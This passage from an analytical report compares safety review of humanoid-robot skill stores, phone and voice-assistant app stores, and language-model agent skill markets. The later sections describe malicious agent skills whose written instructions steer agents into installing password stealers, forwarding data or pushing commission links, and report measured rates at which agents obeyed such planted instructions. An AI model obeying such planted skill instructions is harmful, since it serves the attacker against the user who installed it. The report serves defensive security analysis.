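Doosan's checks are lighter. The company promises in its guide to decide on a new module within two or three business days, but the guide doesn't list the criteria. A reviewer with one robot could not fit the tray skill's 100 hours of test trips into that time and would have to rely on the developer's results. Doosan Robotics also awards a "Mate" certificate to products that work with its robots. Either Doosan or the partner company can carry out the tests, and a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone which of them did.

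Doosan gives customers one useful control. Only someone with administrator rights can open the store on its robots, according to Doosan Robotics' *Store Module*. A care home could use such a rule to stop a night worker from installing a dance skill.

### Review in the newer stores

Hugging Face's documentation shows that an app can reach Reachy Mini owners through the company's store with little checking. An app appears in the store if its description file contains a certain tag, which the company's publishing tool adds automatically. The tool also checks the app's structure, entry points and metadata, much as AEROS does. According to Hugging Face's *Apps*, the developer can switch these checks off when publishing.

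A developer can also ask for "official" status. Hugging Face's *Make and publish your Reachy Mini App* asks for a brief explanation of what the app does and says that staff will review the request, but its only stated criterion is that the developer thinks the app is "production ready". When Hugging Face published that guide, the robot's dashboard offered an install button for official apps, but the current documentation says owners can click Install on any community app. This openness is defensible for physical injury, because the robot is a small desktop model, but it is harder to defend for an app such as a baby monitor that could fail silently.

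Unitree's robots are far more powerful, and the company appears to have published no review rules. Users can upload models for labor movements as well as dances to its store, eHangzhou reported when the beta launched. A listing shows the developer and the supported robots, according to RoboStore's *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*. RoboStore, which sells Unitree's robots, also summarized the developer manual, which explains how to package an action, upload it and manage its versions. The summary doesn't mention any review by Unitree. The first public descriptions of the store also covered neither review procedures nor simulation requirements, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree launches humanoid robot motion App Store for robot skills*.

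Unitree may well check skills privately. It publicly limits its store to the G1 and requires a minimum version of the robot's system software, CnTechPost reported. These requirements prevent some of the failures that occur when a skill moves to a different robot, but they don't test the skill.

Similarly, OpenMind does not seem to have published review rules for its app store. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that operators can install apps from the store "without custom integration". A review would arguably matter more there than at Unitree, since one skill may run on several makers' robots, of different sizes and strengths. LimX's verification step is also unclear from the launch reports.

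The mixed record of phone and voice-assistant stores suggests that review would not solve every problem, even if all these stores adopted it. But published criteria would at least let buyers know whether "approved" means that an engineer ran the skill on a robot or that a program found the required files.

### When the developer changes the skill

Suppose the tray developer retrains the policy and releases it as version 1.3. The 3,000 trips without a failure were evidence about version 1.2. To make the same claim for the new version, the developer needs another 100 hours of trips, and a developer who releases an update every week is unlikely to do that.

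Some stores make it easy to release an update without a new check. The developer of a published Reachy Mini app can change it by uploading new code to the same place. When a robot's owner updates the app, Hugging Face's software installs the latest version. The documentation doesn't indicate that staff review an official app again after its developer changes it.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much has changed. Qin and colleagues cite research on software libraries in which about a third of releases contained changes that could break other programs, regardless of their version labels. They also describe a new version of a grasping skill that squeezes 40% harder and skips an optional check of the hand's alignment. It works faster and succeeds more often, but anomalies rise from 5% to 18% of runs, and the robot's procedure for recovering from a failed grasp depended on the alignment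 check. The robot's force limit would not catch this problem, because no single action exceeds it.

Their framework compares each new version with the old one and with the robot's rules in four ways:

- **Interface:** the planner can still call the skill in the same way and understand its results.
- **Policy:** the robot's rules still cover everything the new version can do. ("Policy" here means a set of rules, not a neural network.)
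- **Behavior:** the new version resembles the old one on six averages from test runs, namely success, time taken, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries.
- **Recovery:** the robot can still recognize a failure, stop safely, and fall back on another skill or the old version.

An interface failure leads to rejection, and a policy failure leads to rejection or human review. A skill with worrying behavior stays in testing. If recovery seems unreliable, the robot may use the new version only while it is ready to switch back to the previous one.

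A new version goes through seven stages. The robot's software registers it without letting the planner use it, applies the four checks, and runs it in the sandbox. In the fourth stage, shadow running, the old and new versions receive the same live inputs and the software compares their outputs, but only the old version controls the robot. If the new version passes, the software activates it, monitors it, and rolls back to the old version if the new one's performance drifts. It keeps a record throughout. The decision to activate a version also depends on the setting, so the framework might activate it in simulation, allow it with conditions on a real robot, and reject it for a room with people in it.

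Shadow running is attractive for a care home because it tests the new version in the home's own corridors and around its residents without letting that version control the robot. But a robot has only one body, so the new version's commands can only go to a simulator, a limitation that web companies using a similar method mostly don't face. If version 1.3 would have turned left where version 1.2 turned right, the camera still shows what is on the right. The comparison is therefore more informative about the first disagreement than about what would have happened next.

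### Six rounds of upgrades on a simulated arm

Qin and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated robot arm with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each skill they prepared six harmless upgrades and eight faulty ones. The four checks alone accepted all 18 harmless upgrades and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. The other six faulty upgrades were deliberately borderline, and the researchers report that later stages caught them.

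The main experiment compared three ways of running the arm over six rounds of upgrades: never upgrading, installing every new version immediately ("plain" upgrading), and using the framework. It was repeated 15 times with different random conditions. The table shows averages for the final round.

| | No upgrades | Plain upgrading | Governed upgrading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
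| Activated upgrades that led to unsafe behavior | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Task runs that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The difference in unsafe activations is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The 60% average has a standard deviation of 49 points, which is consistent with the final upgrade being unsafe in nine of the 15 repetitions and safe in the other six. Governed upgrading had no unsafe activations in 15 repetitions, which by the same calculation as for the tray rules out only a true rate above about 18%. Counting all 90 rounds would lower this limit to about 3%, but rounds in the same repetition aren't independent.

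The paper's claim that governed upgrading keeps most of the benefit of new versions is not well supported. Compared with no upgrades, plain upgrading raised task success by 7.4 percentage points and governed upgrading raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance (p = 0.094), and the researchers estimate that it would take 25 to 30 repetitions to settle this. An operator who cares about injuries should still accept the smaller gain, but one who only wants to avoid unsafe upgrades could get nearly the same result here by never upgrading.

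Of the regressions that the sandbox and shadow stages detected, 40% showed up only in shadow running. The sandbox missed every case in which a new version kept retrying under live timing. This supports testing a skill in the conditions in which it will run, although the "live" conditions in this experiment were also simulated.

Rollback worked about four times in five (79.8% in the paper's abstract, 79.6% in its detailed results), and the rate was similar whether the trouble came from noisy sensors, slow motors or unfamiliar objects. It would probably be lower on a real robot. As the researchers point out, a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm has to move back to a safe position, perhaps while touching something. The robot also needs a way to stop safely before it changes software, and going back to version 1.2 of the tray skill doesn't undo the harm that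 triggered the rollback, such as spilled tea.

The researchers also estimated results for fewer stages. With only the interface and policy checks, which can work largely from a manifest, the system caught half of the faulty upgrades, and 16.7% of activations were unsafe. A store that checks only declarations is in roughly this position. But the one-half figure has little meaning outside the experiment, because half of the planted faults were interface or permission faults. They calculated these results from recorded data instead of rerunning every version of the system, though they did rerun two variants and found differences of less than two percentage points.

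Stricter vetting can also block good upgrades. In a separate experiment with three sets of rules, the framework caught every faulty upgrade but apparently rejected 54% of the harmless ones under the most relaxed rules and 64% under the rules for spaces shared with people. The paper labels these figures "false accept" rates, but its discussion treats them as rejections, and no other reading is consistent with catching every faulty upgrade. The paper doesn't explain why the first screening test rejected no harmless upgrades.

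Qin and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their study. They didn't use a real robot, so their results don't account for worn motors, communication delays or people. They tested three simple skills on one arm, not a fleet. They also designed the faults themselves with the four checks in mind, and real faults from retraining may not fit those categories. The scores they publish for individual upgrades show no case in which the recovery check caused a rejection, even among the planted faults.

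The timings suggest another gap between the experiment and a real arm. One repetition of the upgrade experiment took 89 milliseconds, but the researchers say checking a single upgrade in the physics simulator takes two to five seconds, so at least the timed run presumably used something simpler than full physics.

The most serious limit for a care home is that the behavior check compares averages, which the researchers acknowledge can miss rare events. If version 1.3 of the tray skill spills less often but fails to stop for a person once in 5,000 trips, all six averages could still improve.

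## What app-store review has caught and missed

Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung had years of experience with third-party software before the first app store for humanoid robots opened. Their record is the best available test of whether central review, in which one company checks software before customers can get it, makes third-party software safe. The companies publish how many submissions they reject. Researchers have deliberately submitted bad software and analyzed software already in the stores.

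### Two million refusals

The latest full-year figures are for 2025. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* covers a store of about 2.2 million apps, and Google published a shorter summary for its Play store in February 2026.

| In 2025 | Apple | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | No figure in the summary |
| Refused | 2,093,244 submissions | More than 1.75 million apps |
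| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | More than 80,000 |
| Apps removed after release | 166,899 | No figure in the summary |

Apple refused 23% of the submissions it reviewed, but many of those refusals had little to do with danger. About 65% of refusals cited Apple's "performance" rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, and 7% cited its safety rules. One refusal can cite several rules. Apple counts each submission separately, so an app refused three times adds three refusals to the total.

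A count of refused apps doesn't measure how many harmful ones got through. Reviewers who refuse 1 million harmful apps in a year miss about 10,000 if they catch 99% of those submitted, and 250,000 if they catch 80%. In general, if reviewers catch a fraction c of the harmful apps submitted and refuse R, they miss R(1 − c)/c. Neither company's figures include c.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In 2024 Google rejected 2.36 million apps and blocked 158,000 accounts, according to TechSpot, so both numbers fell sharply in 2025. Google takes its latest figures as a sign that its protections discourage bad developers. That may be right, but rejections would also fall if reviewers had become worse at spotting bad apps.

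Removals after release are better evidence of what review misses. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud in 2025, and another 72,271 mostly because they were outdated. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that nearly 59,000 apps passed review as ordinary games or utilities, such as puzzles or calculators, before their developers changed them to commit fraud. Reviewers may have judged each of these apps correctly at the time. The true number of such apps is probably higher, since Apple can count only the ones it discovered.

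To estimate c, somebody has to submit software that they know breaks the rules and count how much of it the reviewers accept.

### Voice skills written to break the rules

In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) tested the review of third-party programs for two voice assistants, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. Amazon calls these programs "skills", and Google called them "actions". Between April 2019 and July 2020 the team submitted 615 programs, each breaking one of 55 rules on content or privacy. Some contained advertisements or hate speech, and others asked children for personal information.

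| | Submitted | Eventually certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon certified 193 of the 234 Alexa skills at the first attempt. The researchers changed the other 41 so that the forbidden content no longer appeared in a short test, and Amazon eventually certified all of them, 38 at the second attempt. Google's reviewers did better against the same method, especially with programs for children.

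The main weakness was that reviewers normally tried fewer than three spoken responses. By the calculation used earlier for the tray skill, even three clean trials rule out only failure rates above 63%. Amazon's reviewers also relied heavily on a form in which developers described their own skills. In one case, the developer stated on the form that a children's skill did not collect personal information. The skill asked for a full name, and the tester, whether a person or a program, entered full names, but Amazon still certified it. Amazon's decisions were also inconsistent. It refused one skill twice, giving different reasons, and then approved it with the same content.

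The team also tested 755 published Alexa skills for children, chosen because they had a privacy policy or poor ratings, and found that 31 (about 4%) broke the rules. It tested all 114 of Google's actions for children and found one that did. A store can evidently have few violations despite very weak review, as long as few developers try to abuse it. The same could easily be true of a robot store in its first years, so a lack of incidents would be poor evidence that its review works.

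Users overestimated how well they were protected. In the team's survey of 203 users, 71% of Alexa users said they definitely or probably trusted Amazon to detect inappropriate content, and 90% of Google Assistant users said the same of Google.

Amazon told the researchers that it had added certification checks, and Google promised to keep improving its process. The percentages for Google no longer apply, because it shut down its third-party voice actions in 2023.

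### A skill that changes after approval

Better testing before release wouldn't have caught changes that developers made to Alexa skills after Amazon approved them. A skill's code can run on its developer's own server, where the developer can change it without sending anything to Amazon. Lentzsch and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 by publishing a skill that Amazon had approved and then changing its code to ask users for additional information.

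NC State's *Study Reveals Extent of Privacy Vulnerabilities With Amazon's Alexa* (2021) describes a study of 90,194 skills. Amazon did not verify developers' names, so anyone could publish a skill under the name of a trusted company. Of 1,146 skills that requested sensitive data, 23.3% had no privacy policy or one that was misleading or incomplete. But the researchers found no substantial real-world abuse of another trick, giving a skill a name that Alexa might confuse with another skill's.

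Amazon later added checks after release. Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?* that Amazon re-tests skills for some weeks after publication and removes those that fail, but does not monitor them continuously.

A robot store could prevent some of these changes. If the whole skill is on the robot, the store can record a digital fingerprint of the approved files, and the robot can refuse to run anything that doesn't match. That would stop a developer from quietly replacing the tray policy, but it wouldn't help with a talking skill that depends on a language model on someone else's server. iPhones already run only code that carries an approved digital signature, and developers still changed tens of thousands of apps after review, presumably often through material the apps loaded from a server.

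### Few people read permission requests

When reviewers miss something, permissions can still limit the damage. In 2011 Android depended on them because Google did not yet review apps. Before each installation, the phone listed the permissions the app required, and the user could accept them all or cancel.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and interviewed 25 others, whom they watched installing apps on their own phones. In both groups, only about 17% looked at the permissions during an installation, and 42% of those interviewed didn't know that the list of permissions existed. The survey also included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and eight of 302 people (3%) answered all three correctly.

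An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. About half of the answers contained at least one correct option. A careful minority did use the list, and 20% of the laboratory group could describe an installation they had cancelled because of it. That minority could warn others through reviews, which 71% of survey respondents had read before their last download. But three laboratory participants said they had stopped looking at the lists, which is understandable when about 90% of apps triggered a warning.

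Android apps now ask for sensitive access, such as the camera, when they first need it, and users can refuse a request and still keep the app. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, a 2021 study that combined real settings from 4,636 Android users with interviews and surveys, identified several common misunderstandings of this newer system. Another 2021 study, run in four languages on five continents, found that users' expectations had a surprisingly large influence on whether they granted access, according to the University of Toronto's *Smartphones and privacy*.

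Users' expectations are a reasonable guide to permissions on a phone, where most people can see why a map needs their location. A care home manager is unlikely to know how much force a tray-carrying skill needs. The decision also affects residents, who never see the request. A platform maker would therefore do better to set physical limits itself and ask the operator only about things they can judge, such as whether the robot may use its camera in bedrooms.

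### More access than an app needs

Permissions also fail if the platform can't grant them narrowly. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) covered 499 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's system for controlling locks, lights, alarms and other home devices, and compared the commands each app could use with those in its code.

One study found that 276 of the apps it examined (55%) had access to commands they never used, because the platform grouped commands together. For example, an app that only needed to lock a door automatically could also unlock it. That extra command is the more dangerous one, because an unwanted unlock leaves the house open to burglars, while an unwanted lock might shut a family out for an hour.

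In addition, 213 apps (43%) received whole groups of functions that they hadn't requested. When a user chose a device for an app, SmartThings gave the app access to everything the device could do. An app that asked only to monitor a door lock's battery could therefore also operate the lock. Developers couldn't avoid this because the platform offered no way to request less access. In a survey of 22 SmartThings users, more than 70% were interested in a battery-monitoring app and would let it access their lock, but only 14% thought that such an app could learn the door code.

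The researchers told SmartThings about the problems in December 2015. In May 2016, *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system* (2016) reported that the company was working on fixes and analyzing old and new apps, but that a recheck a few weeks earlier had found door codes still exposed. Samsung's *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022) announced that the company would begin removing the old app system on 30 September 2022, and SmartThings gave 31 December as the shutdown date for the old integrations. Samsung gave speed and reliability as its reasons, so the removal isn't clear evidence that the company fixed the permissions.

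One reason to divide permissions finely from the start is that developers come to rely on excess access. Of the 499 apps, 68 already used functions they had never requested. One app that gradually brightened the lights to wake people up also changed the lights' color without having requested that ability. Stricter permissions would have broken such features. Most robot stores have small catalogues, so their owners can still make this change with little disruption.

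### Verifying the developer

Closing a bad developer's account achieves little if the same person can open another under a new name. Google already verifies the identity of developers on Play, and in its February 2026 summary it described plans to extend this to Android apps from other sources. It planned to open verification to all developers during 2026, with a lighter process for students and hobbyists who share apps with a limited number of devices.

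This will eventually be a condition for ordinary installation on most Android phones. In August 2025, Google announced that it planned to introduce the requirement in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and in other countries from 2027. On that schedule, the requirement is only a few months old in four countries by late 2026, which is too early to judge its effect.

Google writes that verification has worked well on Play, but its summary doesn't separate the effect of verification from that of review. Verification probably deters people who plan to cheat, because a verified identity is harder to replace than an email address. It does much less to prevent mistakes by honest developers, which may well cause most injuries from robots. Some independent developers object that the verification rule gives Google power over apps distributed outside its store.

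### Whether safety requires a single store

That objection is part of a larger dispute about closed stores. For most of the iPhone's history, Apple let people install apps only from its own store, and it has defended this partly as a way to protect users. Some premises of that argument are much stronger than others.

The strongest premise is that many people try to distribute harmful software, and the number of fraud cases gives Apple's critics little reason to deny it.

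Apple must also show that its review stops much of that software. It stopped more than 22,000 submissions with hidden or undocumented features in 2025, but the share of such software it catches is unknown. Developers reply that review is inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues documented this for voice assistants, where the same program could fail one day and pass another. In 2025, developers appealed 26,305 of Apple's app removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6% of that number. Apple says the rate is low because most of these cases involve fraud or illegality. But Apple also decides the appeals, so the low rate could mean either that its removals are accurate or that it is reluctant to reverse them.

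Another premise is that software from outside the official stores is more dangerous. Google found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play in 2025, and Apple blocked 28,000 illegitimate apps on pirate storefronts. Unreviewed sources are clearly risky, but these numbers are little evidence about a rival store that reviews its apps, the kind competition authorities want to allow.

The case for a single app store is weakest in assuming that a company can protect users only by running that store. Google's security software is a counterexample, because it scans apps from any source and blocked 266 million risky installation attempts in 2025. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other stores but lets it take proportionate security measures, and Apple runs a basic check on apps from those stores. Apple can fairly object that this check covers less than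 its full review, so customers of other stores may encounter more scams. That objection supports a more thorough check across all stores, which doesn't require Apple to be the only seller.

Competition authorities also argue that review serves commercial ends. In its 2024 antitrust case, the US Justice Department accused Apple of invoking privacy and security only when they suited its business interests. Apple earns a commission on many purchases made through its store, and some of its "business" rules govern how apps may charge. In 2025, Apple cited business rules in 283,820 refusals and safety rules in 151,159. These figures show that review enforces more than safety, but not that the motive is improper, since some payment rules protect customers and Apple lists many privacy rules under a separate heading. In a case brought by the game company Epic Games, a US court accepted in 2021 that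 security was a legitimate reason for Apple's restrictions.

The dispute is still changing the rules. In June 2026, Apple announced changes to the iPhone's software in Brazil, and in August it announced changes for apps in the EU.

Robot makers have a better technical case for control than phone makers, because they know the motors and balance software that skills depend on. This justifies requiring the maker to check a skill before it can move the robot, but not limiting skills to a single store. Each manufacturer whose robots OpenMind's store supports could test skills for its own machines and leave the selling to OpenMind.

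### What robot stores can copy

Verifying developers' identities would be the easiest app-store practice to carry over to robot stores, because there are still few enough developers for a store to check their documents by hand.

App stores' ability to withdraw apps is also worth copying. A store can stop offering a dangerous skill within minutes and send every connected robot a command to disable it. Disabling a phone app mid-task is usually harmless, but a robot carrying hot tea should first put the tray down somewhere safe. The care home would also need another way to serve drinks that day.

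The SmartThings study supports giving each skill the least access it needs. The skill for giving way to people doesn't need to speed the robot up or move its fingers. But if the platform maker offers only one permission called "movement", the skill will be able to do both, however careful its developer is.

Checks after release matter as much for robots as for phones, but they take more labor and equipment. Amazon can test a voice skill repeatedly from an office, whereas re-testing the tray skill requires a robot, a tray and someone to clean up spills. Reports from robots in use could replace some of this testing if the store collects data on near misses and emergency stops as well as complaints.

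The harder difference to overcome is that a test of a robot skill carries over much less well than a test of a phone app. Phones of the same model are nearly identical, so a reviewer who sees an app work on one iPhone learns a lot about how it will work on others. The result of a robot test depends on the robot's body, the load and the room, as with the roller-grabbing policy.

Learning from mistakes is also often safer for app stores than for robot stores. Most of the harm in app stores' records is fraud, unwanted content or loss of privacy. These can be serious but seldom injure anyone, and a bank can sometimes return stolen money. If a robot knocks over a care-home resident who uses a walking frame, withdrawing the skill can only prevent later falls. The care home should therefore check that its own robot, trays and corridors meet the conditions of the store's approval before the robot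 starts work.

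## What plugin and skill markets for language-model agents have shown

Language-model agents have their own markets for third-party software, which resemble a robot skill store more closely than a phone app store does. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Many robots use the same kind of model as their planner. The markets are new, but *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.4 million available skills.

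### From plugins to skill packages

In 2023 OpenAI let other companies extend ChatGPT with plugins. A plugin was a web service with a written description, which the model read to decide when to call the service and what to send it. OpenAI withdrew plugins in 2024. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation that traced the plugins' safety and privacy problems to third-party authorship and reliance on natural-language descriptions.

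Later systems kept both features. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools. A tool server publishes a list of its tools, with a description of each. The agent fetches the list at run time, the model picks a tool, and the server runs it and returns the result. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025), which applies the protocol to manufacturing, points out that nobody has to connect a particular model to a particular tool in advance. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), a server can also supply ready-made prompts, which go word for word into the model's context, the text it works from.

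Skill packages rely on text even more. A package is a folder with a main file of written instructions for a task, and sometimes scripts and reference material. The agent first sees a short description, then loads the full instructions if they seem useful for the task. Only about 10% of the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues collected included code files, although written instructions can also contain commands for the agent to run. Researchers also use the word "skill" in other ways, and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts six meanings, from program code to small additions to a model's weights.

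### Instructions that change what the agent tries to do

A skill's instructions enter the model's context next to the user's request, so they can change the agent's goal before it calls any tool. Pan and colleagues therefore distinguish a skill's influence on the agent's reasoning from its influence on the agent's actions, and argue that a security system has to control both. A phone app can also misuse its access, but it doesn't change how the phone's owner makes decisions.

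Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill that offered advice on banks and brokerages. Its instructions made the agent recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. No single action looked wrong, because a financial adviser should look up and recommend products, but the agent was now serving the publisher's interests as well as the user's.

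The usual defenses against hostile text are poorly suited to skill files. Developers try to make models follow instructions from the user and treat text from emails or web pages only as information. *Skill-Inject* (2026) points out that a skill file consists entirely of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, so a defense can't rely on separating instructions from information.

The same could happen with the object-fetching skill in the care home. Its developer might add, with good intentions, the line "Residents dislike waiting, so take the quickest route." The line contains no code and needs no new permission, but it could lead the planner to send the robot through a crowded dining room. No test of the grasping policy would reveal this.

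### ClawHub from open publishing to scanning

The best-documented market is ClawHub, the skill store for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that often has broad access to its user's computer and accounts. Attackers began uploading malicious skills almost as soon as ClawHub opened. In early February 2026, the security company Koi reported that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, and it later raised the count to 824 as the store grew. Many of these skills were disguised as useful tools and led the agent or its user to install password-stealing software.

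OpenClaw responded that month by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill. OpenClaw automatically listed skills that the service judged benign, kept suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. The service also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any known virus.

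Unit 42 studied the store from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanning had not blocked. Two installed software that steals data from Macs, and a third delivered similar software and was built to evade scanners. The other two were the financial adviser and a skill that recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme whose operator bought first and profited at the expense of later buyers. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them. The count includes only the skills that one team found and described, so it doesn't show how many others remained.

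Since June 2026, OpenClaw has scanned each new version of a skill before publishing it, using VirusTotal, its own search for dangerous code patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which also checks the skill's instructions. A language-model agent weighs the results and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings alone don't block a skill. Buyers also get a "Skill Card" that lists the publisher, what the skill can do and what the scan found.

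These rules are stricter than any that humanoid stores have published, and they cover updates. But Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, acknowledge that none of the three scanners fully observes what an agent does when it runs the skill. ClawHub's review is like inspecting a robot's skill module thoroughly without testing it on the robot.

Other directories have had similar trouble. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and added malicious code later, and that one family of copies had been downloaded 1.7 million times. In November, the company AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories containing another set of fake skills, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). One of the fakes was still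 on the directory skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills differ by a factor of more than 100. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, gives two very different figures for the same 3,984 skills.

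| Count | Skills examined | Result | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, automatic scan | 3,984 | 534 with a critical issue | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, confirmed by hand | 3,984 | 76 malicious | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned*, an audit of ClawHub | 2,556 | 49 likely malicious | 1.9% |
| ClawHub's own automatic verdicts, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 malicious | 0.3% |
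| *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), for the directory skills.rest | 25,187 | 21 confirmed by their behavior | 0.08% |

The standard of proof explains much of the difference. Researchers flagged 814 skills on skills.rest as suspicious and confirmed only 21 after checking how they behaved. The Snyk team didn't have time to review every skill it had flagged, so its count of 76 is a minimum, and its count of 534 probably includes harmless skills. The team reports no critical alarms on 100 popular skills from another directory. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, which would produce about 117 false alarms among the roughly 3,900 other skills.

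The Snyk count covers every skill that ClawHub had ever hosted by 3 February, including many it had removed. Only eight of the 76 malicious skills were still available when the report appeared. By the end of May the store was about 17 times as large, so 76 malicious skills would have been a much smaller share.

Counts also depend on a few publishers with many skills. The Snyk team counted copies under different names separately, and found that one party had produced more than 40 skills on the same pattern. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) collected 6,309 listings in which the median publisher had one skill and the largest had 266, enough to move the overall rate by four percentage points. The two 1.9% figures are not fully independent, because both studies name skills from some of the same publishers and so partly count the same campaigns.

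A store also can't simply block every skill a scanner flags. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested one scanner that caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. At those rates, in a store with 10,000 skills, 2% of them malicious, it would flag about 180 malicious skills and 5,400 harmless ones, so about one in 30 flagged skills would be malicious.

Combining scanners helps less than one might expect because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the flagged skills on ClawHub were flagged by only one of the three scanners. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 that ClawHub labeled malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. These numbers don't show which scanner is more accurate, because ClawHub assigns its labels with a language model that takes the scanners' results as input.

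### Malicious and careless developers

Many unsafe skills come from developers who intend no harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills load outside material, such as web pages or forum posts, where a stranger could plant instructions for the agent. Some developers had left their access keys in the published files. One skill, for a social network with about 1.5 million agent users, regularly downloaded new instructions from the network's website. The researchers didn't accuse the network of an attack, but whoever controls that website can change the behavior of all those agents at once.

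Even a carefully written skill can set off an alarm. In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for researchers, 28 of 34 critical findings came from rules that are also triggered when a skill uses its own access key to contact its own service. Many such skills are meant to work this way.

A store can ban a malicious developer, but it needs to tell a careless one about the fault so that they can fix it. Counts that mix the two are a poor guide to which response a store needs. Honest mistakes may cause most injuries from robots, partly because attackers can make money from stolen passwords but would rarely profit from making a robot spill tea. Most of the scanning on ClawHub would do little to detect a tray policy that brakes too hard.

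### Permissions checked at every action

SkillGuard is one attempt to limit the damage from skills that get past a scanner. Each skill's manifest lists the permissions it needs, such as reading files or sending data to a website. An entry can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's consent, and can restrict it to a certain folder. SkillGuard checks every tool call against this list before the call runs. If a command could do several things, a second language model first identifies which permissions it would use. For example, a document-editing skill might contain a false "backup" step that sends the document to a stranger. SkillGuard would block the step because the manifest doesn't list sending data to the web.

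Pan and colleagues tested this on three agents by planting a harmful instruction in each of 50 skills. One version of the instruction blended in with the legitimate steps, and the other was blunt.

| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent carried out the blended instruction | 53 of 150 (35.3%) | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| Agent carried out the blunt instruction | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 27 of 150 (18.0%) |
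| Agent completed the legitimate task | 108 of 124 (87.1%) | 100 of 124 (80.6%) |

Successful attacks fell by almost half, which is useful but far from a guarantee. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI completed fewer tasks, 32 of 41 instead of 40.

Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill legitimately needed. An email skill must be able to send messages, so SkillGuard couldn't stop an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox. Another attack changed words in a document the skill was supposed to edit. A tray-carrying skill would have the same weakness, because it uses the same motors to walk carefully and to hurry past a resident. SkillGuard's list of hardware permissions covers cameras, microphones, screens and input devices, but not motors.

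The test also favored SkillGuard because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves, using the harmless versions of the skills. In a store, a malicious developer would write the manifest and could request whatever the attack needed. On the other hand, the test automatically approved every request declared in a manifest, and the researchers argue that real users would refuse some. But few Android users read permission lists, so automatic approval may be realistic.

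The choice of agent mattered more than SkillGuard. Google's Gemini CLI carried out 27 of 50 blended instructions even with SkillGuard, while Anthropic's Claude Code carried out two of 50 without it. Claude Code's rate was lower partly because it also completed fewer legitimate tasks. All three agents ran on small models, and the rates could be quite different with the strongest current models.

### Asking a person only about unverified skills

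A second proposal, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), argues that people who have to approve every risky action soon approve everything without reading it. The paper proposes giving each skill one of four verification levels and asking for approval less often for skills with more evidence behind them.

| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions that need approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
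| Unverified | None | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted person has examined the skill and signed for it | Those the manifest doesn't list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed adversarial tests | Those the manifest doesn't list |
| Formal | A computer-checked proof covers the skill's behavior | Those the manifest doesn't list |

An action is irreversible if the software can't restore the earlier state on its own, as with sending an email. Metere calls the formal level "aspirational". Each level applies to one exact version of a skill, so any change cancels its tested status. An agent can't raise a skill's level while it is running.

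A skill passes the adversarial tests if the changes observed in a set of files exactly match the actions that its log lists as approved and carried out, in both type and target. If the log shows one approved deletion but two files are missing, the skill fails.

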